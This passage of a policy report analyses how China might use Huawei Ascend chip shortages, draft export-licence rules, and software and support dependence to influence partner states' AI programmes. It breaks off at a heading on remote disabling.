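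China's big internet companies want more chips than Huawei can supply. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, which US rules still let Nvidia sell in China. One source said that buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. If so, at least 2.7 million cards would go undelivered, almost twice Huawei's annual output. Many of these buyers might accept Huawei's 950PR instead, since Epoch AI considers a Nvidia card closely related to the RTX PRO 5500 to be the 950PR's nearest equivalent. ByteDance also plans to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from a smaller supplier, Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai, according to *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026).

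Orders probably overstate real demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for more than it needs. But orders would have to be greatly inflated for there to be no real shortage. According to Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and perhaps later in China.

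### What has gone abroad

Xu gave the clearest account of Huawei's chip exports at the autumn press session. Xu said Huawei had no plan for a full overseas expansion, but had run tests and supplied very small quantities to a few countries that badly needed the chips. Xu did not name the countries or give figures. Huawei has published no export count for 2025 or 2026, and most of the known offers don't include a chip count either.

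In June 2026 Huawei was considering deploying Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In September The Straits Times listed Malaysia and Egypt among the markets Huawei was exploring. Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). That budget covers the whole project, so it doesn't show how many chips Malaysia might buy.

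Huawei has also begun to rent out computing power. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that foreign customers could buy access to Ascend 950 clusters from 30 November 2026, again with no stated capacity. For now, Chinese companies seem to have little large-scale AI computing abroad. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

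Despite the shortage, China can supply a few chosen partners. An order of 5,000 chips a year would take a third of 1% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, or about 1.6% of the 950DT supply if the partner insisted on that chip. Beijing could easily find that many for a friendly government. It would have much more trouble supplying ten governments with 50,000 each, or even one with the 200,000 that Liao considers suitable for a frontier laboratory.

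### Rationing as a form of power

In a shortage, the seller has to decide who gets the goods. It could raise the price until demand matched its supply of chips. Huawei has raised its prices, but buyers are still queuing, so some would presumably pay more. Anyone who gets a chip at the current price therefore receives something worth more than they paid. Wagner argued that a seller who takes the full value of a deal in cash has no political influence left. By charging less than buyers would pay, Huawei leaves room for whoever controls the queue to ask for something else in return.

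Shortage also changes what happens to an order if nobody intervenes. When chips are plentiful, an order normally ships unless someone stops it, but in a long queue it normally waits until someone moves it forward. A partner then needs China's continuing goodwill to receive any chips. It has to keep asking, and each delivery looks like a favour. Officials can punish the partner just by ceasing to help, so they don't have to announce a delay, and there may be no written order to leak.

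A supplier can limit the quality of the chips it exports as well as the number. It could fill an order for 5,000 chips with 950DTs, or with 950PRs, which are much slower at generating answers. Memory can vary too. Epoch AI assumes in its model that the 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 gigabytes, although Huawei lists a version with 144. A single copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes, which would take fifteen of the 96-gigabyte chips or ten of the 144-gigabyte ones. A partner that received its full order in the 96-gigabyte version could therefore run only two-thirds as many copies as with the 144-gigabyte version.

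It is unclear who would decide which customers get chips first. Xu says that Chinese customers do, but a company with a large home market and a government that wanted self-sufficiency would put them first anyway. Nobody has shown that Beijing moves particular foreign customers up or down the list. It could do so through export licences or by speaking privately to Huawei, and a foreign buyer might never learn which method it had used.

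A serious objection is that a supplier with little to sell cannot make anyone depend on it much. A partner that receives 500 chips a year loses only 500 a year if China stops supplying them. It also knows that its orders are a low priority for China, so it is likely to keep its software working on Nvidia chips and maintain its contacts in the grey market. Shortage therefore limits how much a cutoff hurts the partner, although it also means that China loses little by imposing one.

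China could partly overcome this by concentrating its exports. Sending 20,000 chips to one partner would create much deeper dependence than sending 1,000 to each of twenty. If Xu is right about 2029, China may also have far more chips to offer by the end of the decade. More states could then come to rely on Huawei, but it would be harder to blame a late delivery on limited factory output.

The shortage also makes it hard for a partner to tell political pressure from an ordinary delay. Suppose the partner sees a 10% chance that Beijing is holding back its shipment, which would certainly make it late. If the shortage makes 80% of other shipments late, a late delivery raises the partner's estimate from 10% to only about 12%. If just 10% of other shipments were late, the same delay would raise it to about 53%. A partner that mistakes an ordinary delay for pressure might even offer concessions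 to end it.

### From deliveries to pace

A partner's programme runs on all the chips it has, including those from earlier years. A simple formula connects that stock to deliveries:

next year's chips = (1 − failure rate) × this year's chips + deliveries

Suppose a partner starts with 10,000 chips and 10% of them fail each year. Both numbers are illustrative, and actual failure rates will vary with cooling, workload and the supply of spare parts. The table compares steady deliveries, a quiet halving of deliveries and a complete cutoff.

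| Year | 5,000 delivered a year | 2,500 delivered a year | No deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 14,000 | 11,500 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 17,600 | 12,850 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 20,840 | 14,065 | 7,290 |

Three years after a cutoff, the partner still has 73% of the chips it began with. If the cutoff also covers spare parts and losses rise to 20% a year, about half remain after three years, or 5,120 chips. Gas, by contrast, can be burned only once, so a country without new supplies can last only as long as its stored fuel.

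The cutoff damages the partner's plans much more than halving deliveries does. By the third year, the partner has about a third of the 20,840 chips it expected, and any data centres it built for the rest are partly empty. Halving deliveries leaves it with about a third fewer chips than planned, but its total still grows every year. That could suit a supplier that wants to slow a programme without starting a quarrel, since the partner's officials would struggle to point to anything they had lost.

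How many chips a partner needs from China depends on how fast it wants to expand its stock. To keep 10,000 chips running, it needs only 1,000 new ones a year, which it might be able to smuggle. To double its stock every year, it would need 11,000 in the first year, 22,000 in the second and 44,000 in the third. The third-year order would be about 3% of Huawei's 2026 output, or 14% of its 950DTs. A partner that wants to expand quickly therefore gives China more control over its pace and is more likely to be affected by China's own shortage.

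### A moving frontier

Counting chips understates the damage from a cutoff, because newer chips perform better. Huawei plans for the 960, due in 2027, to have twice the performance of the 950, according to Epoch AI. If the partner's second- and third-year deliveries were 960s, its stock after three years would match the performance of about 30,300 of the older chips. With a cutoff, it would still have 7,290. The ratio between the two outcomes would rise from 2.9 to 4.2.

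The leading laboratories' computing power is growing much faster than that. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the computing power behind a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, or about 74-fold every three years. The partner with steady deliveries of newer chips only triples its computing power in that time, so it falls more than two years further behind the frontier. A cutoff would set it back by about one more year, because frontier computing power grows 4.2-fold in a year. A partner of this size could not train a leading model with or without a cutoff, so the threat of one has little effect on whether it can.

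The threat matters more for running models, because those are getting larger too. Liao put current models at around 5 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, 10,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each could hold at most 384 copies of such a model, with no room left for users' data. If the partner wanted a 10-trillion-parameter model three years later, steady deliveries of the same chips would let it hold 400 copies, so the added chips would barely offset the model's growth. After a cutoff, it could hold only 140. The old machines would still run, but the government would have to serve fewer people or keep using an older model.

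## Chinese export licensing and whether Beijing could cap a partner's AI programme

While chips are scarce, China can slow a partner by serving other customers first. If Huawei later has chips to spare, Beijing would need another way to hold a partner back, most obviously by requiring export licences. In October 2026 it proposed licences for several kinds of AI technology, including that used in very large computing clusters. The proposal does not cover finished chips, so it would restrict what a partner can build with Chinese help more than what it can buy.

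### The draft of 16 October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to it in Announcement No. 48. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

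The technical thresholds are in an annex. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) and Rong Zhihui's article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026) both go through it, and their accounts match on the main items.

| Technology | When an exporter would need a licence |
|---|---|
| Large models | Training took at least 10^26 operations, or the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten |
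| AI chip design | The chip uses a 14-nanometre or finer process, or advanced packaging |
| Computing clusters | The cluster has more than 10,000 accelerators |
| AI agents | The system passes one of several tests, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once |

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies only to models that Chinese companies export, so a partner that used Huawei chips to train its own model with that much compute would not need China's permission under this item.

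The draft also does not cover the most common ways of selling AI abroad. In its published Q&A on the draft, the commerce ministry says that companies may offer even restricted models to foreign users through apps, websites and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, is also exempt. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own machines.

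Some exports would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would take effect almost as soon as the company files. These exports include new open-source releases and the technology for overseas computing centres that Chinese companies build and run. A partner would therefore find it easiest to get large-scale Chinese computing from a centre run by a Chinese company, but China can also cut off that kind of supply fastest.

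One part of the announcement took effect the day it appeared and requires companies to register before they export any listed technology, including exports already under way. The duty applies when they sell the technology, license it for use abroad or transfer control of its owner to a foreigner, and the commerce ministry can add other cases. They must give the recipient's name and country and the technology's purpose and expected price. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a Chinese state-media commentary account, reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have both registered and gone ahead with their releases.

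Unlike a licence, registration does not require a company to wait for approval, but it does give officials a list of who is buying which technology and why. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, the advantage of seeing what passes through a hub, would then extend to sales that involve no Chinese cloud service.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. Token Runner found no amended or final version on the commerce ministry's website on 28 October. The licence requirements will bind exporters only when the ministries adopt a final catalogue, and the thresholds could change before then. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the ministries had already adjusted some of the AI items in response to companies' concerns.

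### Finished chips and the dual-use list

The catalogue covers technology, such as designs, manufacturing methods and source code. Products made with it are generally exempt, as Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* also reports. On Rong's reading of the chip items, Huawei and Cambricon could not freely hand over their design drawings or intellectual property but could still sell finished chips abroad.

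This distinction could make a partner more dependent on China. The partner could buy Ascend chips without a licence under the catalogue, but it would need Beijing's permission to get help designing competitive chips of its own. If Beijing refused, the partner would be left with poor alternatives, which would keep Beijing's bargaining position strong.

A complete cluster is harder to classify, because the supplier delivers both goods and know-how. Besides the chips, the customer needs fast connections between them and software that divides up the work and keeps a training run going when chips fail. Rong lists these among the restricted cluster technologies and concludes that a Chinese company would need a licence to export the full hardware and software plan for a 10,000-accelerator centre, for example to the Middle East or South-East Asia.

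The ministry has not explained how it would treat Huawei engineers who assemble such a cluster abroad. But in its answer on solar power, it says that companies often transfer controlled technology when they install, adjust or upgrade a production line, and that those doing such work must apply for a licence. If officials took the same view of clusters, a partner could freely buy 20,000 chips but might have to wait for permission to get them working together.

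Goods come under a different set of rules, the Export Control Law and the regulations on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a licence for goods listed in the commerce ministry's licensing catalogue, *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Finished accelerators fall outside the October draft, but these rules can still apply to them. Whether a particular chip or server needs a licence depends on the technical entries in the dual-use list, and the ministry can add entries by announcement.

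If Beijing put accelerators on that list, it could set much more specific conditions than those in the technology catalogue. Licensing can depend on the destination. China Briefing's *Dual Use Item and Technology Catalogue 2025vs2026 Comparison* (2026) describes entries for drug ingredients that apply to exports to particular countries, including Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. In August 2026 the commerce ministry tightened its controls on drone-related items for the United States alone, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government (2026).

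Licensing can also depend on the user. In February 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce put 20 Japanese entities, including Subaru and TDK, on a watch list because it could not verify who would use the items they bought or for what. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities* explains that exporters selling to them can no longer use the simpler licensing procedures. China also has a stricter control list. Jiang and Xiong, of the law firm Han Kun, write that exporters may not sell dual-use items to anyone on it.

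The law also covers resale. In June, the commerce ministry added 20 more Japanese entities to the control list and barred people outside China from passing them dual-use items of Chinese origin (MOFCOM, 2026). A similar rule for accelerators would let Beijing supply a partner's universities while forbidding them to pass the chips to a military institute on the list. Inspectors would have difficulty detecting a transfer inside the partner's territory, but Beijing could refuse the next shipment if it learned of one.

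### How Beijing directs private companies

Formal licences matter less if the government can tell companies what to do. Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek are separate from the government and have commercial reasons to sell abroad, but Beijing has overruled such interests, even when the company had moved abroad.

Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, but Beijing was still able to block its sale to an American company. Meta announced that December that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Rong, several Chinese ministries began to investigate within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase. Manus announced in August that the deal was off.

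Beijing has also accepted harm to companies that use AI chips. It reportedly refused to admit Nvidia H200 chips that were waiting in Hong Kong, although Washington had begun to license the H200 for Chinese customers. The H200 is still useful for training, and Chinese internet companies were short of hardware. Keeping it out protected demand for domestic chips but hurt those companies. A government willing to do this at home might also make Huawei give up some foreign sales. Huawei would lose less from this while Chinese buyers are still queuing for the same chips.

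Beijing kept a company out of American ownership in one case and kept American chips out of China in the other. Both decisions served its policy of technological self-reliance, and neither involved pressure on a partner state. Withholding chips from a friendly government would serve a different purpose, and Beijing would have to weigh the harm to the relationship. The cases do show that a company's wish to make a sale would not stop Beijing.

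Officials can also intervene before a product is released. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) says that by July the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. After such a discussion, a company may hold back a product without being ordered to, and a foreign customer would see only that the product was unavailable.

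### What a limit of 10,000 chips would do

Suppose Beijing refused to help a partner build any cluster of more than 10,000 accelerators. Let each chip perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Ascend 950DT at 8-bit precision. Suppose also that the partner gets 40% of that speed in practice, after delays in memory and communication. The cluster then performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

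A training run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. The table gives the time for other cluster and training run sizes. The largest cluster is the size Huawei's Liao Heng considers suitable for a frontier laboratory.

| Chips in the cluster | Days for 10^25 operations | Days for 10^26 operations | Days for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 | 2,894 |
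| 50,000 | 6 | 58 | 579 |
| 200,000 | 1.4 | 14 | 145 |

Under the limit, a run of 10^26 operations would be slow but possible. It would take 289 days, or 579 if the partner's engineers got only 20% of the chips' speed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that frontier training runs grow by a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, they would become about three times larger in 289 days, so the finished model would already be well behind. A run of 10^27 operations would take almost eight years, which in practice rules it out.

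A partner could get round the 10,000-chip limit by buying several smaller clusters. Huawei's newest system links up to 8,192 chips, so each one would fall below the limit. The partner could then join three of them, with 24,576 chips in total, using published methods that the draft exempts. Traffic between the systems would be slow, but even if the chips achieved only 25% of their speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 188 days, which is less time than it would take on the 10,000-chip cluster that Beijing allowed.

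Beijing could close this gap by limiting the total number of chips it delivers. It would need to require licences for finished chips or quietly instruct Huawei, since the draft catalogue does neither. It would also have to watch for chips bought through other countries.

A partner could do a great deal even under a firm limit of 10,000 chips. If each chip had 96 gigabytes of memory, the partner could hold more than 600 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the copies would not all have to be in one cluster. A government could use them to translate intercepted messages, write software or analyse satellite pictures.

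Adapting an existing model also takes much less computation than training a new one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Suppose a partner trained an open model with 50 billion active parameters on another trillion tokens of military or police text. That would take 3 × 10^23 operations, which the cluster could finish in about 21 hours.

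A limit on cluster size could therefore stop a partner from training frontier models, but it would do little to control what the partner uses AI for. To control that, Beijing would have to restrict particular models or users. The draft bans the export of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of models trained on what China classes as its core data. A partner could still build its own military system around a Chinese model that is already public.

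### Why Beijing might slow a partner

Beijing might want to limit the size of a partner's clusters to keep its own technological lead. A limit would stop the partner from training models to rival China's but let it go on using Chinese ones. The talks with Alibaba and others about restricting overseas access to advanced models show that officials care about who gets China's best technology. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says that updating the catalogue prevents others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. But Cui is mainly complaining about countries that restrict China's own research, and Manus was sold to an American buyer. Beijing's known concern is about rivals acquiring Chinese technology, whereas most partners are too far behind to threaten China's lead.

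Preventing misuse is a stated aim of the draft. The commerce ministry wants to ban the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, because attackers, possibly including non-state groups and "malicious entities", could use it against power grids, defence systems or government networks. Limiting cluster size is a poor way to prevent this, since running a harmful model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controls on the model itself would work better, at least until somebody publishes an equivalent.

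Beijing could also slow a partner's AI programme to honour an understanding with Washington. AsiaOne reports that the two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. Voice of America (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement.

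No public commitment from these meetings covers third countries. A private one is possible, but there is no known evidence of it. The two governments would find it hard to avoid discussing third countries if they ever agreed to limit the size of training runs. Chinese chips in Russia or American chips in the Gulf could then support runs that neither government allowed at home, so each would want the other to restrain its customers. China's registration records would help it restrain its own, though they cover technology and not deliveries of finished chips.

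Beijing also has reasons to help its partners expand their AI programmes. The industry ministry's plan for 2026 to 2030, reported by the state broadcaster CCTV (2026), encourages Chinese companies to build and run computing centres and AI infrastructure in emerging markets. More foreign users would strengthen Huawei's software and give China more influence over technical standards. A partner that uses AI well may also be a more valuable ally, and one whose growth is blocked has more reason to look for another supplier. These benefits probably outweigh the small risk that a partner catches up, except where China fears a specific military use.

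The commerce ministry says the revision is routine, like several others it has made since 2001, and is "not aimed at any particular country, region or entity", in Token Runner's translation. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes the ministry's assurance that the vast majority of AI technologies will remain freely exportable. The draft's thresholds support the ministry's account, since they are technical and name no country, unlike the dual-use measures against the United States and Japan.

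Neutral thresholds can still produce unequal treatment, because officials decide on each licence and will know which country is asking. Two partners could apply for the same cluster technology, and one could get it in a month while the other waited a year. Researchers could look for such disparities once the catalogue is in force, although they would have to allow for differences in intended use.

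The ministry has openly announced one preference, a promise of easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for the technology they need to train people, share technology and write common rules. A partner that joined would risk losing this easier access if it later fell out with Beijing, even if no official ever refused it a licence.

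## What the supplier still controls after the chips are delivered

An export licence gives Beijing a say over chips before they leave China. Once they arrive, the buyer owns them but still needs Huawei's help to get them running, repair them and adapt them to new AI models. China could slow a partner's AI programme by limiting that help, even if it delivered every chip. How much depends mostly on software, and on whether the partner's own engineers can do the work instead.

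### From installation to replacement

A large cluster needs heavy power supplies, liquid cooling and thousands of cables, and Huawei sells their installation as a package. According to Techzine, the company aims to deliver an AI data centre in four to six months and has provided this service for more than 130 projects worldwide. A partner building its first such centre alone would probably take longer.

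The chips exchange data over Lingqu, a network technology that Huawei designed. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026), Lingqu has 15 times the bandwidth of traditional network protocols and a delay of 200 nanoseconds per hop, compared with two microseconds. A partner that replaced broken Lingqu equipment with ordinary network switches would lose much of that speed. To keep it, the partner would have to get parts from Huawei or take them from another section of its own cluster.

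The cluster also needs CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes its main parts: drivers and a runtime that manage memory and start programs, a compiler that turns code into instructions for the chip, and a communications library that moves results between chips. Firmware, the low-level software on the device, has to be compatible with all of these. *AscendCraft* (2026) used drivers and firmware that matched its release of CANN for its experiments on writing Ascend programs automatically. A partner that wants a newer CANN may therefore need new drivers and firmware too, and Huawei could hold up the upgrade by withholding one of them.

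When something goes wrong, the maker often has information that the customer cannot get. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, ran two large models on 16 Ascend 910 chips. Under sustained load the chips sometimes stopped, and the only diagnostic information was numeric codes and memory dumps from Huawei's compiled code. Yu could not trace the cause, so he used a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a failure. Huawei's engineers, who can see how that code works, might have found the fault.

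*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) explains that a model generating text can run across many chips, so one failed chip may leave the others idle. Huawei at first restarted the whole cluster when this happened. Its later software works around the fault while keeping most users connected. A partner without spare parts could strip some machines to repair others, as air forces under embargo do with aircraft, but its cluster would shrink.

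Huawei also decides how long to support old chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei unveiled a system built on the coming Ascend 960 in September 2026, when customers had, by Huawei's count, more than 1,000 large systems built on the older 910C. If Huawei stopped writing software for the 910C, those systems would still run today's models but might run later ones badly. It has not done so yet. TrendForce (2026) reports that Huawei's software for DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, covered two older product lines as well as the 950.

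### Moving a program from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free toolkit, rather than programming the chip directly. PyTorch calls small programs, known as kernels, to carry out operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The kernels come from CUDA on Nvidia chips and from CANN on Huawei's. A plug-in lets PyTorch call CANN instead of CUDA, so a simple program written for Nvidia chips may need few changes to run on Huawei's.

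When CANN has no kernel for an operation, or only a slow one, a programmer has the hard job of deciding how to cut the data into blocks, where in the chip's memory to keep each block, and how to keep the chip's different arithmetic units busy. *CANN Bench* (2026), a paper with a Huawei researcher as its contact, says that new model families keep bringing designs that require this work again, and that programmers can no longer keep up by hand.

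Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, to fix faults. Some of the faults caused crashes, but one corrupted the model's output without an error message. Yu also had to turn off several features that would have sped up the models. One of the two services worked best with about four streams of requests at once, and its total output fell at six.

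Yu tested two demanding models on a single system, and both eventually gave correct results. Yu expects later software to fix several of the faults. A government running a simpler model should have less trouble.

The best measurements for training come from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*. They moved training programs from Nvidia H100s to Ascend 910Cs and then had an AI agent tune them. The table shows their results for a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each run used eight chips.

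| Set-up | Training time (seconds) | Compared with the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| H100, with Nvidia's compiler optimisations | 128 | 1.0 |
| H100, without them | 338 | 2.6 |
| 910C, first working version | 563 | 4.4 |
| 910C, after up to 12 hours of tuning | 283 | 2.2 |

Huawei's 910C is rated at about 76% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100. If that were the only difference, training on the 910C would have taken about 168 seconds. Software can also greatly affect speed. On the H100, the compiler made the program run 2.6 times faster by combining and removing operations, but Huawei's compiler could not produce a working version of the whole program.

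On four other training programs, the 910C at first took 2.8 times as long as the H100 on average, and tuning cut that to 1.5 times. If those ratios held in a large cluster, 10,000 910Cs would do the work of about 3,600 H100s before tuning and 6,700 afterwards. Huawei could therefore nearly double a favoured partner's useful computing by lending it good engineers, and the increase would not show up in counts of chip shipments. However, Chen and colleagues used at most eight chips at a time, and large clusters bring further problems.

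DeepSeek ran into these problems while developing its R2 model. Chinese authorities had urged it to train on Huawei chips, but performance was unstable, connections between chips were slow and CANN had limitations, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Huawei sent a team of engineers to help. DeepSeek still had to return to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

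DeepSeek had more success with V4, but it took a long time. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports that a Chinese state-media account attributed the delay to the months DeepSeek spent reworking its software for Ascend. The South China Morning Post reports that within hours of V4's release, Huawei announced that its full range of large Ascend systems was "fully adapted" to run the model.

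### The cost of changing supplier later

Engineers who work with CANN learn which versions are compatible, what the error codes usually mean and which features to leave off. Little of this knowledge helps with another maker's chips. Kernels written for Ascend's memory and arithmetic units also need rewriting for different hardware. Each new version of the software can require fresh patches and tests, which Yu compares to a recurring tax.

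Yu concludes that engineering costs more than hardware in such a system. That is plausible for 16 chips, which would cost $320,000 at Epoch AI's assumed price for the 950DT. In a large cluster, however, the hardware can cost far more than the engineering. Suppose a government wants to replace 10,000 chips, worth $200 million, with another maker's, and needs 20 engineers for nine months to move its programs. At $100,000 a year each, the engineers would cost $1.5 million, less than 1% of the price of the chips.

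The delay costs more. If the new cluster lasts five years and does only half the work it could during those nine months, the government loses 7.5% of the cluster's value, or $15 million. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that switching costs are a greater burden for small programmes. For a large programme, finding the engineers may be harder than paying them, especially if the same people have to keep the old cluster running in the meantime.

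Leaving Huawei for Nvidia should be easier than the move that Yu and Chen and colleagues studied, because developers usually write for CUDA first. A partner that keeps its programs in ordinary PyTorch and writes few kernels of its own could switch even faster. An embargoed state's main obstacle would then be getting Nvidia chips.

AI agents are making it easier to move software both to and from Chinese chips. Chen and colleagues spent no more than 18 hours tuning any program. But their main agent ran on an American model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used hints based on how each program ran on Nvidia chips. A state under American sanctions might have trouble getting access to the model or the chips.

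CANN should also improve as more people use it. *What DeepSeek V4 means for Huawei and Nvidia*, from the newsletter aiproem, argues that DeepSeek's work gives Huawei a demanding program to learn from, although CANN has not caught up with CUDA. As CANN improves, foreign customers will need Huawei's engineers less, but they will also have less reason to switch suppliers.

### How software steers the choice of models and uses

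Huawei influences which models its customers use by adapting some before others. TrendForce reports that Nvidia's chips used to be the only ones that could run a major new model on the day of its release, while others typically took months. V4 was the first model that several Chinese chips could run on release day, but SemiAnalysis found that neither Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM software for serving models nor AMD's ROCm worked well with it at first.

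A partner with Huawei chips can have a strong Chinese model running almost immediately. If it preferred an American or European open model with an unusual design, it might have to wait for Huawei to write the missing kernels or write them itself. Many governments would choose the Chinese model because it already works.

The difficulty of training also pushes partner states toward adapting a Chinese model instead of building their own. Huawei provides sample programs for fine-tuning DeepSeek's V4, which means training it a little further on the user's own material. A ministry could use them to adapt the model to its language and files. To train its own model from scratch, it would have to solve the kind of problems that drove DeepSeek back to Nvidia.

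Huawei also sells chips, models and tools together. In Türkiye, Huawei Cloud planned to offer local AI computing by early 2026, along with its Pangu models and ModelArts development platform. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a programme to adapt models such as DeepSeek's on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the minister's office later retracted the remarks about Huawei. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

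Adapting a Chinese model is often sensible, but the partner gets any political slant and gaps in knowledge the developer left in the model, and further training may remove only some of them. The partner also trains fewer people who could build a model from scratch, so it would be starting late if it later wanted independence.

The version of the chip also affects what a partner can do with it. The 950PR's slow memory would matter little to a police force that wants to sort a million intercepted messages into categories, because each answer is only a word or two. The chip would be much worse for AI agents that write software, because they produce long outputs. By choosing which version to deliver, China could make some uses more expensive than others without forbidding any.

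All of this could happen for purely commercial reasons. Huawei's largest customers are Chinese and want Chinese models, so it adapts those first. There is no public evidence that Beijing has told Huawei which models to support abroad.

### Owned, managed and rented clusters

A state can own a data centre and still be unable to run it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to see what a system is doing, make decisions about it and carry them out. Three common arrangements divide that ability differently between the partner and its supplier.

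| | Partner owns and runs the cluster | Partner owns it, Huawei staff run it | Partner rents from a Chinese cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier can see | Orders, fault reports and any logs the partner sends | Also how busy the cluster is, who uses it and often what they run | Also stored data, unless the customer has encrypted it |
| What the supplier can stop | Updates, parts and later chips | Also daily operation and repairs | The whole service |
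| How soon it hurts | Months or years | Days or weeks | Minutes |

When Huawei staff run the cluster, the partner's ability to operate it without them depends on what its own people have learned. The government can keep the machines, but to run them it also needs the passwords, the configuration records and someone who understands those records. Local engineers who have worked beside Huawei's for two years could probably take over after some disruption. If they have only watched, the cluster might stop at the first serious fault.

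Renting gives the supplier the most control. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 service to foreign customers on 30 November 2026 and promises that the system can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes, according to TechNode. A customer that has struggled with unexplained crashes would find that attractive. The weaknesses of Huawei's software therefore encourage partners to rent, which gives China the most leverage.

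The location of the machines also affects who controls them. In mid-November 2026 a cluster of 950DTs for foreign customers began work in Shantou, on China's southern coast. It stands at a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables, and a Chinese company, Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, operates it. According to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), customers send their data to China and get back only the results. The partner therefore has neither legal nor operational control of the cluster. The project cost about $150 million, which would buy at most 7,500 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price, even if all of it went on chips.

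Huawei also runs cloud services inside other countries. When it launched an AI cloud in Nigeria in August 2026, Huawei Cloud advertised that customers' data could stay in the country. Local storage makes it easier for Nigerian courts and regulators to reach the data, but it does not stop Huawei from closing an account or refusing a request for more capacity.

Not every customer will depend on the service. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) attributes the overseas demand to geopolitics and a wish to diversify suppliers. A company that rents from both an American cloud and Huawei can move its work if either fails to provide service, but a sanctioned ministry that rents only from Huawei has no other provider and no machines of its own. Huawei is not publicly known to have cut off a foreign customer's AI computing for political reasons.

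### Remote disabling

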